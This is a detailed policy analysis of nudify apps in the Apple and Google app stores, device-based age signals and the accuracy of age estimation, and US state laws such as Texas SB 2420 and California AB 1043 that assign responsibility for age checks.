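| January | Apple | 47 | 28 according to Apple, 27 according to the researchers |
| January | Google | 55 | 31 |
| April | Apple | 18 in the main searches, more through suggestions | 15 |
| April | Google | 20 in the main searches, more through suggestions | 7 |

After the April report, Apple also gave the developers of six apps 14 days to fix them and found no violation in another seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*.

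Apple restored two of the 28 apps it removed in January, according to *Dozens of nudify apps found on Google and Apple's app stores* (Bonifield, 2026), and campaigners say Google reinstated many. Restoring an app isn't necessarily a failure of enforcement, because the developer may have fixed it. In January a video app called DreamFace turned a clothed woman topless on request, but by April it would only put her in a bikini. The Polish developer of a dress-up app released a stronger filter for Android the same day it replied to the researchers. Small developers can evidently make these changes quickly once someone threatens their place in the store or their reputation, but the stores weren't solely responsible, because the researchers had contacted many of the developers directly.

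The download and revenue figures are a poor measure of abuse because they cover everyone who installed or paid for these apps, including people who only wanted to swap faces with a film star. Some developers also dispute the researchers' standard. Kindroid, a companion app that produced a bikini picture, argued that swimwear isn't sexual content. Sherman cites a later figure of $3.9 billion, but that total includes Grok, and many of Grok's subscribers presumably pay for other features.

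Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's app stores by hand and found that 109 of them, or 70%, could make deepfake nudes, Indicator reports. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. This is better evidence of how common the problem is among face-swap apps than the results of a search for "nudify", which naturally turns up suspicious apps, because the researchers tested apps that market themselves as harmless fun. Apple and Google could do the same check on every face-swap app they approve, given that a university team managed it for 155.

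### Who should find these apps?

In May, UltraViolet (2026), an American women's rights group, and 53 other organizations asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. The groups argue that the stores share responsibility for the abuse because they host the apps, direct users to them through searches and advertisements, and typically take 15% to 30% of the revenue. The groups treat April's revenue figure of $122 million as an increase on January's $117 million, but the two reports covered different sets of apps.

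Apple said that its rules ban nudify apps, that it had rejected and removed many of them on its own initiative, and that it had blocked many of the search terms before it saw the April findings. In 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*, a Google spokesman said that Google Play doesn't allow sexual content and that the company was still investigating. He told the researchers that Google acts when people report violations.

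The advertisements are the campaigners' best evidence because Apple sells and places them in its own store. An app store can plausibly miss one bad app among nearly two million, but when a search for "deepfake" shows a paid advertisement for an app that makes nudes, Apple has had a second chance to check that app and has earned money from promoting it.

It is harder to judge how much the stores catch without outside help. In an April letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple how many nudify apps it had found through its own processes and how many people it employed to look for them (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Apple's annual totals don't include either figure. Outsiders kept finding more apps. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters in July. The letters named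 eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (TechSpot, 2026).

### Apps that hide from reviewers

Apple tightened its App Store rules in October. Apps that host users' content must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that hide their real purpose during review and reveal it after approval. Developers who do this can lose both the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

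Apple acknowledged that its guidelines already banned nudify apps and hidden features. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, the software developer Tsai (2026) argues that stronger wording won't help because Apple's reviewers can't catch an app that changes after they approve it.

A WIRED investigation that Tsai quotes supports him. In November the magazine described a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites, many of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches. When someone downloaded one of the apps, it sent details such as the user's location and language to the developer's server, which used them to select either the innocent version or one that made explicit images. One way to get the explicit version seemed to be clicking an ad on one of Meta's platforms before downloading the app. A reviewer who opened the app directly might see only a language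 tutor. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

Expulsion is a stronger penalty, but threatening it doesn't help Apple find these apps. To do that, Apple would have to retest apps after approval, using ordinary accounts and following the same advertisements customers do. Expelled developers may also return under another name, as malware authors have done on the Mac.

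Removing the apps would also have left the network's websites open. Apple and Google have some influence there because many sites use their payment and sign-in systems. In his letter, Ossoff asks Apple what it has done about nudify services that use its sign-in. Withdrawing sign-in or payments would make a site less convenient and less profitable, but people could still visit it.

### Removals that governments wanted

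In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She had concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China, and the company had ignored her request to stop or withdraw the app from German app stores. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, which made it hard for her to enforce an order against the company.

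Kamp reported the DeepSeek app under a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act that requires platforms to review such reports promptly but leaves the decision to them. Neither store announced a removal in the months that followed. Delisting the app would have stopped new downloads in Germany, but people could still have used the website or DeepSeek's open-weight models, which they can run without sending any data to China.

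Apple acted much faster on ICEBlock, the app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that her department had demanded the app's removal, and Apple took it down the same day. Apple cited information from law enforcement about risks to officers' safety. People who had already installed the app could keep using it. The developer said the app was lawful and later sued federal officials, arguing that they had violated his right to free speech by pressuring Apple.

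ICEBlock wasn't an AI assistant, but the three senators contrasted the companies' inaction over Grok with their "speedy decisions" to remove it and other apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement. The comparison is fair on speed, since Apple removed ICEBlock within a day but gave xAI several chances to fix an app that had already broken its rules. However, the Trump administration asked for ICEBlock's removal, while opposition senators asked for Grok's. Grok also belonged to a much larger company, which could fix the problem without shutting the app down, whereas ICEBlock's whole purpose was to report agents' locations. Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

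The iTorrent case showed that Apple can also block apps in rival European app stores. If Apple withdrew notarization from a chatbot, whether because a court had found it illegal or because a government merely disliked it, the developer could reach iPhone users only through a website.

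## How a device-based age check works and where it fails

Removing an app from a store takes it away from adults as well as children. An age check lets the developer keep the app available and treat the two groups differently. The developer can run the whole check itself, for example by asking each new user for a passport. In a device-based check, a parent or user enters a birth date while setting up the phone, Apple or Google turns the date into an age signal (a message that gives an app the user's age range), and the developer decides what to change in the app.

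Winecoff and Cooper see a privacy advantage, because the family enters the birth date once and each app learns only an age range. But the protection depends on every step working. A chatbot with excellent safeguards for teenagers won't apply them if a 14-year-old's phone reports an age of 18, or if the phone has the right age but the chatbot never requests it.

### What Apple and Google tell an app

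Suppose a chatbot has one set of rules for children under 13, another for ages 13 to 15 and a third for everyone older. Its developer would send the ages 13 and 16 to Apple's Declared Age Range API. For a 14-year-old, the API would return a lower bound of 13 and an upper bound of 15. A developer can name up to three ages, according to Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app*, and each range must span at least two years, which makes it harder to work out a user's birth date.

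The phone's response depends on a setting. "Always Share" sends the range automatically, "Ask First" shows a prompt, and "Never Share" blocks the request without showing the user anything. Parents choose the setting for children in their Apple family group. Children whose parents manage their Screen Time settings can't change it, according to Apple (2025).

Apple also tells the app whether the user or a guardian declared the age, or whether Apple has confirmed it. Until iOS 26.5, Apple distinguished ages confirmed by payment card from those confirmed by government document, according to k-ID's *Platform age signals*. Developers now get a single "confirmed" label, so they know less about how strong the evidence is.

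Google's Play Age Signals API is similar. Unsupervised users see a prompt, while parents of supervised children decide in the Family Link app, according to Google's *Request age signals*. Google launched the signals in Brazil in March. Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that Australia and Canada would follow by mid-August and all other countries later in the year.

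| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Age ranges | Up to three ages that the developer names in each request | 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18+, unless the developer sets other ages |
| Who agrees to share | The user, or a parent for a child in a family group | The user, or a parent in Family Link |
| What the app receives | The range, who declared or confirmed it, and some parental controls | The range and a grade for the evidence behind it |
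| If the user or parent declines | A refusal, with no age | A "not shared" status, with no age |
| After a birthday | The old range until the anniversary of the first answer, unless the user updates it | The new range within two to eight weeks |

Google's *Understand age signals responses* defines four grades, from A to D. A is an age the user provided, and B is one a parent manages. C covers checks such as a credit card, selfie or government ID, and D covers stronger ones, such as an ID combined with a selfie. But Google returns C and D only where the law requires age verification. Elsewhere, an adult who has proved their age with a digital ID gets the same A grade as a 14-year-old who typed in a false birth date.

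When a parent declines to share a child's age, the app can't tell the child from an adult who declined, so the developer has to guess. Treating everyone without an age signal as an adult leaves some children unprotected because their parents wanted privacy, while treating them all as children takes features away from adults who wanted privacy. Some developers may make this choice without noticing. Expo's *Age range* documents a programming tool that reports a lower bound of 18 on phones running iOS versions older than 26 and on the web. Unless the developer writes extra code, those users all count as adults.

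The rules change where a law makes sharing compulsory, as in Texas. Google can return a "verification required" status, and the app must then send the user to the Play Store to prove their age. Apple can replace the developer's age ranges with those in the law, and the user may be unable to decline. However, PPC Land's *Declared Age Range* reports developers' complaints that some Texas users could still refuse.

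Even an age range carries some privacy risk. Winecoff and Cooper point out that a change of range can reveal a birthday, and that advertisers can combine an age range with other data to recognize a person. They would require operating systems to send age signals only to apps with a legal duty to use them. In June 2025 Kate Charlet, who directs Google's privacy and safety policy, warned that central age checks would spread children's data to every developer who asked for it. Google has since offered its own age signal to every developer on Play. It doesn't share ages by default and relies on consent to protect privacy, but when a family withholds consent, the app doesn't receive an age.

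### How accurate is the age?

Typing in a birth date reveals little about users, but children can easily lie. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, is the best test so far of platforms relying heavily on such declarations. *Bill Study App Store Accountability Act* (2026), an analysis of a Virginia bill, describes a University of Newcastle survey conducted three months after the ban began. More than 85% of respondents under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, although two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age.

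Parents are a better source, since they know how old their children are, but it is hard to get them to set up a child account and keep it in use. Australia's government-funded trial of age-check technology found that parental controls and consent can work but tend to become less effective as children get older, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*. Teenagers are also the children most likely to have their own phones.

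A payment card shows that the person can use a card, which may belong to a parent. A selfie gives better evidence about the person holding the phone. Software trained on photos of people of known ages estimates an age from the face, without needing a name.

The Australian trial ran about 28,000 face tests, mostly on school pupils. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. That sounds precise, but it is a large error when the software has to separate a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. Seven companies' products produced these combined results when they had to admit only people aged 13 or over:

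| True age | Share admitted |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 12 | 63% |
| 13 | 76% |
| 14 | 90% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 16 | 99% |

The products therefore admitted most 12-year-olds and turned away almost a quarter of 13-year-olds. The trial's report describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" by a 13+ check, which its own results contradict. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, had complained of similar inconsistencies in the trial's preliminary findings. Its chair resigned from the trial's advisory board, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. The average error across all seven products was about 2.5 years for 12- and 13-year-olds, so a developer who chose the best one could do better than these combined figures.

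A developer can also use a buffer. An 18+ chatbot might admit people who look at least 21, refuse those who look under 15 and ask everyone in between for a document. This stops more minors but requires a second check for many adults aged 18 to 20. A buffer works poorly for an age limit of 13, because the trial's software reached 95% accuracy only for users aged 16 and over, and many younger teenagers have no identity document.

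The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of software that estimates age from faces. NIST reports that the best program it tested in 2014 had an average error of 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that by October 2024 a program from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16. The two figures cover different age groups, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of progress. Yoti's program wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12, but correctly accepted only 57% of those aged 13 to 16.

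NIST's "Challenge 25" test uses a wide buffer, clearing only people who appear to be at least 25. In the May 2026 results, the best program wrongly cleared 1.7% of underage people. Another program wrongly rejected 6% of females and 12.8% of males who were old enough, which were among the lowest rates yet, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Accuracy also varies with skin colour and ethnicity. NIST tests programs on collections of photos, whereas children in one Australian study described holding pictures of older faces up to the camera or wearing makeup to try to pass a check.

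An identity document gives the most reliable birth date, but requiring one excludes people who don't have one, and collecting them creates a valuable target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that someone had obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 accounts through an outside company that handled age checks. Users had submitted many of these images to appeal a decision about their age. People may also upload a borrowed document, so stronger checks compare it with a selfie.

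Digital wallets can reduce the exposure of personal data. A trusted authority issues a credential that stays on the phone, and the wallet can use it to prove that the user is over 18 without revealing a name, document or birth date. The European Commission and Google Wallet already offer this method, called a zero-knowledge proof. The user still has to obtain the credential first.

| Method | Evidence on errors | Privacy cost |
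|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Over 85% of surveyed under-16s stayed on platforms that relied heavily on it | Low: a birth date |
| Parental attestation | Less effective for older children; no error rate comparable to those for faces | Low to medium: links the child's account to a parent's |
| Payment card | NIST and the Australian face tests don't cover it; a child can borrow a card | Medium: financial details |
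| Face estimation | At a 13+ check, admitted 63% of 12-year-olds and refused 24% of 13-year-olds | Medium: a facial image, even if the company deletes it at once |
| Identity document | Reliable birth date, but a child can borrow the document unless a selfie must match it | High: name, photo and document details, unless a wallet hides them |

### Age ratings and AI companions

To keep a 14-year-old from downloading an adult chatbot, Apple or a parent needs both an age signal for the user and the store's age rating for the app.

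Apple calculates an app's age rating of 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+ from a questionnaire the developer fills in. The developer can choose a higher rating than Apple's but not a lower one, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers must now provide more age rating details*. Mendes reports in *Apple rolls out new App Store age ratings and developer requirements* that developers must count AI assistants and chatbots when they state how often sensitive content appears. This frequency is hard to state for a chatbot because the content depends on what each person asks.

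Google Play also relies on a questionnaire, from the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of rating authorities. The authorities can overrule a developer, but they mostly act on spot checks and complaints after the app is available. Developers have a financial reason to understate the content, since a higher age rating shrinks their audience. The *Bill Study* cites a five-year study of Google Play in which hundreds of leading apps initially had ratings that didn't match their content.

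PPC Land reports that research on 4,346 AI companion apps found 60% had ratings that made them accessible to minors. Teenagers could therefore download many of these apps even if the phone had their correct age and the store enforced every rating. Some of the ratings may be correct, since a 13+ rating may be appropriate for a companion that helps with homework.

Apple has since added a question aimed at these apps. From 16 November 2026, developers who submit an update or change their questionnaire must declare whether the app includes dating features or a virtual companion that engages users in "sexual or romantic content". Apps with either feature must be rated at least 18+. Developers must answer the question for every app by 12 January 2027, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

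The question closes an obvious gap when developers answer honestly. It is less clear what the developer of a general assistant should declare if the assistant will play a romantic partner on request. Apple also relies on developers to tell the truth, and the makers of the "nudify" apps disguised them as language tutors. The *Bill Study* recommends independent audits of ratings. An auditor could test a sample of chatbots with questions a teenager is likely to ask.

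The effect of an 18+ rating also varies by country. Since February, Apple has blocked downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore unless it can confirm that the user is an adult, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. In many other places, the rating blocks a teenager only if the account lists the correct age and the restrictions are on.

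### When the assistant's own company estimates age

System assistants are the simplest case for a device-based age check. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, to users under 13. Since Apple runs both the assistant and the user's account, it doesn't need another developer to request their age and act on it.

Downloaded assistants need that cooperation. Feng writes that developers keep full control over how they use Google's signal, and TechRepublic's *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026) says that its reach depends on developers adopting it and families opting in. Apple's and Google's documentation explains how an assistant can request a user's age, but it doesn't list the assistants that do.

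In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing its own age estimates for ChatGPT, which use signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day they are active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

Unlike a device signal, age prediction can still apply when someone uses the same account on the website instead of the phone app. It can also correct a false birth date if the person's behaviour suggests a younger user. But OpenAI has little data on a new account, and an account that a parent and child share may look like an adult's.

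OpenAI infers age from account activity, so the published results from NIST and the Australian tests of face estimation don't measure how well its system works. To judge that system, an outsider would need to know what share of minors it misses and what share of adults it mislabels as minors, measured on people whose ages OpenAI had confirmed in another way. Both rates are needed because a company can catch every minor by treating everyone as a minor.

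As with content filters, even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its system recognizes 80% of the minors but mislabels 5% of the adults as minors. It would put 80,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the restricted teenage version and miss 20,000 minors. More than a third of the people in that version would be adults.

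### Children whom the signal misses

An age signal describes the account holder, who may not be the person using the device. When a child opens a chatbot that a parent installed on a family tablet, the app receives the parent's age range. Children also use adult accounts deliberately. In a study of 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, the most common ways around age checks were entering a false birth date and borrowing an older relative's or friend's account. In a separate survey of children still on restricted platforms, only 4% to 5% had used a VPN (software that can hide a user's location) or a similar tool.

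Old accounts are a larger gap. Google sends signals under the Texas law only for accounts created after 28 May 2026, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, and Apple applies the law only to accounts created from 4 June. A 14-year-old who already had a phone may therefore escape the new checks for years. In the Australian survey, between 54% and 68% of under-16s kept using accounts they had opened before the ban. Most children in the separate survey hadn't needed a workaround, because the platforms had never identified their accounts as belonging to children.

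Apple's signal also doesn't reach websites. A teenager identified as 14 in the app can type a false birth date in the browser, unless the developer also applies the age from the app to its website.

### How many minors would be protected?

A simple calculation combines these gaps. Take the share of minors who use the app and not the web, multiply it by the share of them whose phones send the right age, and multiply again by the share whose assistant acts on it. With assumed values of 70%, 80% and 90%, the result is:

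0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

About half of minors would be protected, even though each step works for most of them.

Published figures can replace some of the assumptions, though none is an exact match. In a representative 2025 study that the *Bill Study* cites, 47% of parents used parental controls on smartphones. If roughly the same share of phones send a child's correct age, the share protected falls to 30%. The true figure could be higher, because some teenagers without parental controls give their real birth date, or lower, because some parents who use the controls will refuse to share an age.

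Winecoff and Cooper cite a British survey in which 90% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds said their child went online with a mobile phone and 59% said their child used a laptop. At least 49% therefore reported both, so many teenagers could easily switch between the two. The survey covered internet use in general, so it doesn't show how many teenagers use chatbots on a laptop.

The last factor should count users rather than apps, because a signal that ChatGPT acted on would protect far more teenagers than one that a hundred obscure chatbots acted on. There is no published figure for assistants, so the table uses both 90% and 50%.

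| Scenario | Uses the app, not the web | Phone sends the right age | Assistant acts | Minors protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values assumed | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Parental-control use stands in for correct ages | 70% | 47% | 90% | 30% |
| The same, counting only teenagers without a laptop | 41% | 47% | 90% | 17% |
| Parental-control use, with fewer assistants acting | 70% | 47% | 50% | 16% |

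Improving the weakest factor would protect the most additional minors. Under the original assumptions, that factor is web use. If every minor used the app instead, the share protected would rise from 50% to 72%. In the second scenario, the weakest factor is the age set on the phone. Correcting every age would raise the share from 30% to 63%, while moving every minor to the app would raise it only to 42%. Getting the remaining assistants to act on the signal would add three points. But if the assistants that already act on it served fewer than 47% of minors, persuading the others would become the priority.

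The factors also affect one another. Parents who set up a child's phone carefully may also supervise the laptop, which would make the result better than multiplying the factors suggests. But children may leave an app once its restrictions begin to work. After Louisiana required age checks on pornographic sites, searches for sites that complied fell and searches for those that didn't rose.

A model provider could cover some of the gap by combining the device signal with its own prediction of the user's age. If the signal protected 30% of minors and prediction recognized 70% of the rest (again an assumption), the two together would protect 79%. But more adults would also get the teenage version by mistake, and they would have to prove their age with a selfie or identity document, which a device signal could have spared them.

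## Who the law makes responsible for checking age

American states have begun to require device-based age checks, but they assign the checks to different companies. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama require app stores to check each customer's age and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads an app. California, Colorado and Illinois require operating system vendors to ask for an age when someone sets up a device and then pass an age signal to apps. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the second group doesn't require parental consent for downloads.

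Suppose a 15-year-old with a new phone wants a chatbot. In Texas, the app store must establish that she is under 18, link her account to a parent's and wait for the parent to approve the download. Under California's law, a parent enters her age while setting up the phone, she downloads the chatbot without needing a parent's approval, and its developer learns that she is between 13 and 15. The developer and other laws then determine what the chatbot does differently for her.

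### Checks in the app store

Texas Senate Bill 2420 has applied since late May 2026. App stores must verify ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*, and parents must approve a minor's downloads and in-app purchases. Developers must state which of four age groups an app suits: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adults. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which in Texas can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

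Utah passed the first law of this kind in 2025 and rewrote it before the main duties began. The *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) moved the start date to 6 May 2027 and gave stores another 12 months to check the ages of existing account holders. A store doesn't have to block apps that a child installed before the start date, unless a parent withdraws consent or the app changes significantly.

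The amendments also cover apps pre-installed on the phone, which a store can't block because a child never downloads them. When someone first opens such an app, its developer must request the person's age category. The store must supply whatever age information it has and help the developer obtain a parent's consent. Browsers, search engines and messaging apps count as pre-installed apps, but core operating system functions don't.

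Utah relies on families to enforce much of its law. A minor or parent can sue a store or developer that enforces its terms against the minor without parental consent, misrepresents what the parent is agreeing to, or improperly shares age data. A parent who wins receives actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. A family can't sue under these provisions merely because a store failed to check an age.

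Alabama's law starts on 1 January 2027 and Louisiana's on 1 July, according to Inside Privacy.

### An age from the operating system

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whoever sets up a device must state the age of its main user, but nobody has to prove it. Every developer must request the age signal when a user downloads and opens its app.

Many child-protection duties apply only to a company that actually knows a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Under the act's most important rule for developers, one that receives an age signal legally knows the user's age range even if it ignores the signal (CalMatters, *AB 1043*, 2025).

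The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A chatbot developer that negligently failed to request signals for 10,000 children could face up to $25 million in penalties. Operating system vendors and stores that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable if the age turns out to be wrong.

California's law is less strict for existing devices than for new ones. By July 2027, vendors must let the owner of an older device enter an age, but the act doesn't require the owner to do so, so many phones that children already use may never send an age signal.

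The original act covered anyone who develops or controls an operating system, which worried the volunteers who maintain versions of Linux. In September 2026 California enacted AB 1856, which exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that allows copying, redistribution and modification. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), also protects developers who make a good-faith effort to comply. TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law* reports that Windows, Android and iOS are still covered, and that SteamOS, a Linux-based gaming system, might be too because its maker adds proprietary software.

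Colorado follows the same model with more exemptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Age Attestation for Users of Computing Devices* (2026) exempts apps that don't process personal data, most business software, and open-source apps and operating systems. It also protects companies from liability when someone other than the main user uses the device, such as a child borrowing a parent's tablet. Illinois has enacted similar requirements.

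| | Texas | Utah | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force since late May 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Who establishes the age | App store | App store, with a parent's statement for minors | Operating system vendor, from what the account holder enters | Operating system vendor, from what the account holder enters |
| Parental consent to download | Yes | Yes | No | No |
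| Devices | Phones and tablets | Phones and tablets | Phones, tablets and computers | Phones, tablets and computers |
| Existing accounts or devices | Apple and Google apply the law only to newer accounts | Store must check within 12 months of the start | Owner can enter an age, from July 2027 at the latest | Owner can enter an age, from January 2029 at the latest |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Family can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $2,500 or $7,500 per affected child | Up to $2,500 or $7,500 per minor harmed |

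### What each design does for a chatbot

A store law governs whether a teenager can have the app, and under a signal law the developer receives her age range. Neither sets rules for how a chatbot treats her, so any duty to change its answers has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws on AI companions that several states have passed.

A store law also depends on what the parent knew when they agreed. Suppose a parent approves a homework app that later adds a chatbot. Texas law treats a material change to an app's functionality or user experience as significant, so the store would probably need the parent's consent again. Utah deleted that wording this year, and stores there need new consent only when a change to the app's terms or privacy policy affects its data collection, age rating or content description, or introduces purchases or advertisements for the first time. Adding a romantic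 companion that raised the app's rating to 18+ could still require new consent in Utah, but adding an ordinary chatbot might not.

Utah lets a developer ask the app store to keep minors from downloading its app, which would suit the maker of an AI companion meant for adults. California's legislators considered a similar proposal from the film industry and rejected it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, any developer could have avoided the law's duties by barring minors, which would have taken the decision away from families.

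It is unclear how either law applies to system assistants. The Gemini app on a new Android phone would probably count as a pre-installed app in Utah. Siri might be exempt there as a core operating system function, though the statute doesn't mention assistants. California's law excludes software components that aren't offered as separate apps in a store, which may also exclude an assistant built into the system. These legal gaps matter less in practice because Apple already applies its own age limit to Siri AI.

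App store laws do little about websites, so a teenager whose parent refuses the app can still use the website. Utah requires parental consent for a pre-installed browser, but not for each site the child visits. California goes further for people who use both the app and the website. Once OpenAI has received an age signal through the app, the law treats it as knowing the user's age on its website too, but it receives no signal for a teenager who uses only the website.

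An earlier version of AB 1856 would have closed that gap by requiring browsers to pass the signal to websites that already had a legal duty to check age. TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected to covering websites at all because they have no uniform way of receiving and acting on an age signal. Legislators dropped browsers and websites from the bill during the summer.

When a tutoring app uses a model rented from OpenAI, only the tutoring company receives the age signal, and it may not be allowed to pass that signal on. Utah bars developers from sharing age category data with anyone, while California and Colorado bar sharing for purposes their laws don't require. The company can still apply its own teenage settings. It is less clear whether it could tell OpenAI to use safeguards for a 13-year-old, since that instruction would reveal the user's age range.

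The states also differ on which age a developer must use when its own estimate conflicts with the signal. If the phone reports that a user is an adult but ChatGPT's age prediction suggests the user is 15, Utah requires the developer to start with the lower age when setting up safety features. In California, the signal prevails unless the developer has "clear and convincing" information that it is wrong. A parent's statement about a child's account meets that standard, but a prediction based on the hours someone is active may not. Utah's rule would protect more children who use adult accounts but would also put more adults in the teenage version.

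### The Texas case

Two groups challenged the Texas law in October 2025: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members have included Apple, Google and Meta, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth advocacy group. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on 23 December, nine days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and admit minors only with a parent's consent (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

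Pitman applied strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Requiring an age check before anyone can download a news app is hard to defend under that test, because minors have a right to read most of what the app contains.

A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the law take effect in late May and gave its reasons on 4 June. The panel found in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Ken Paxton* (2026) that Pitman had probably used the wrong test. It reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange and accept terms that few children could understand. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, so Texas needs only a reasonable fit between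 the law and an important goal such as protecting children's privacy. The panel added that the law might not regulate speech at all.

The panel also objected that Pitman's order was too broad because it barred Texas from enforcing the law against anyone. It reasoned that any relief should be limited to the students who sued and to identified CCIA members. That limit might make little practical difference if Apple and Google were among those members, since they run the two main app stores.

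Both groups asked the Supreme Court to block the law. CCIA (2026) emphasized how much protected speech its members' stores and apps carry. The students argued that minors were losing access to news, educational material and creative platforms every day, according to MediaPost's *Groups Seek Emergency Block On Texas Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026). On 6 July the Court declined without comment. The law remained in force, but the Court didn't decide whether it is constitutional.

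At a Fifth Circuit hearing on 4 August, Texas's solicitor general, William Peterson, compared an app store to a shopping mall and described the law as a rule about contracts. He asked the judges to return the case to Pitman with that guidance (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*). No ruling had been reported by early December, so the Texas law still applies.

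Both comparisons are partly right. A child who installs a chatbot enters a contract, which often lets a company store intimate conversations. She also gains a way to ask about history, religion or her own health, and the law lets a parent block that access before she has asked anything. The panel relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld another Texas law, which required age checks on pornographic websites. But that law covered material that states may keep from minors, whereas SB 2420 also covers weather apps and homework assistants.

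Another case may affect the outcome. In October, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Ken Paxton* (2026), a challenge to a separate Texas law that requires companies to filter content for underage users. The court also threw out a July panel opinion that had partly upheld a block on that law, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. The full court's decision will bind later panels on any First Amendment question the two cases share.

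California's design is easier to defend because it doesn't require a parent's consent or proof of age. A court might still object that the law compels every developer to request each user's age, including developers with no legal reason to know it.

### The dispute over responsibility

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has campaigned for age checks in app stores. The best argument for them is that parents could prove a child's age once, through a store account they may already use to approve purchases, instead of sending documents to dozens of companies. Small developers also wouldn't have to build their own checks. Some child-safety groups add that stores have misled parents about the apps parents are approving. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute told the Fifth Circuit that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, often inside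 apps that stores presented as safe for young teenagers.

Meta also stands to benefit if another company does the checking. Winecoff and Cooper attribute much of legislators' interest in these laws to lobbying by online services, "most notably Meta". Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for store-based checks. Meta's self-interest helps explain why it wants another company to supply users' ages despite its own detailed knowledge of them, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

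Apple and Google would rather share the work with developers. The device would supply an age range, and the developer, who knows what the app does, would decide how to act on it. Apple objects to collecting identity documents and to being legally responsible for developers' compliance. As Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook urged legislators to let parents supply a child's age when they create the account. A store-wide check also collects information from millions of people to whom no age limit applies, such as adults who only want a weather app.

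These companies have a commercial interest too, since a signal law gives them fewer duties and less liability than a store law. Google and Meta both supported California's bill, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. Meta has therefore backed both designs, each of which makes another company supply the user's age. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also supported California's bill, so child-safety groups don't all favour store laws.

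Winecoff and Cooper, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, want legal responsibility to stay with app developers. They compare a developer to a restaurant, which buys ingredients from many suppliers but is still responsible for the safety of the meal. On this view, OpenAI could use Apple's age signal, hire a verification company or build its own system, but it couldn't blame Apple if the result failed to protect teenagers. A law that prescribed one source of age data would weaken the incentive to develop better ones.

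Winecoff and Cooper would limit the duty to services that are large or especially risky, so not every small developer would need an age check. They would also limit operating system vendors' duties to mobile devices and, unlike California, wouldn't have every app request a signal.

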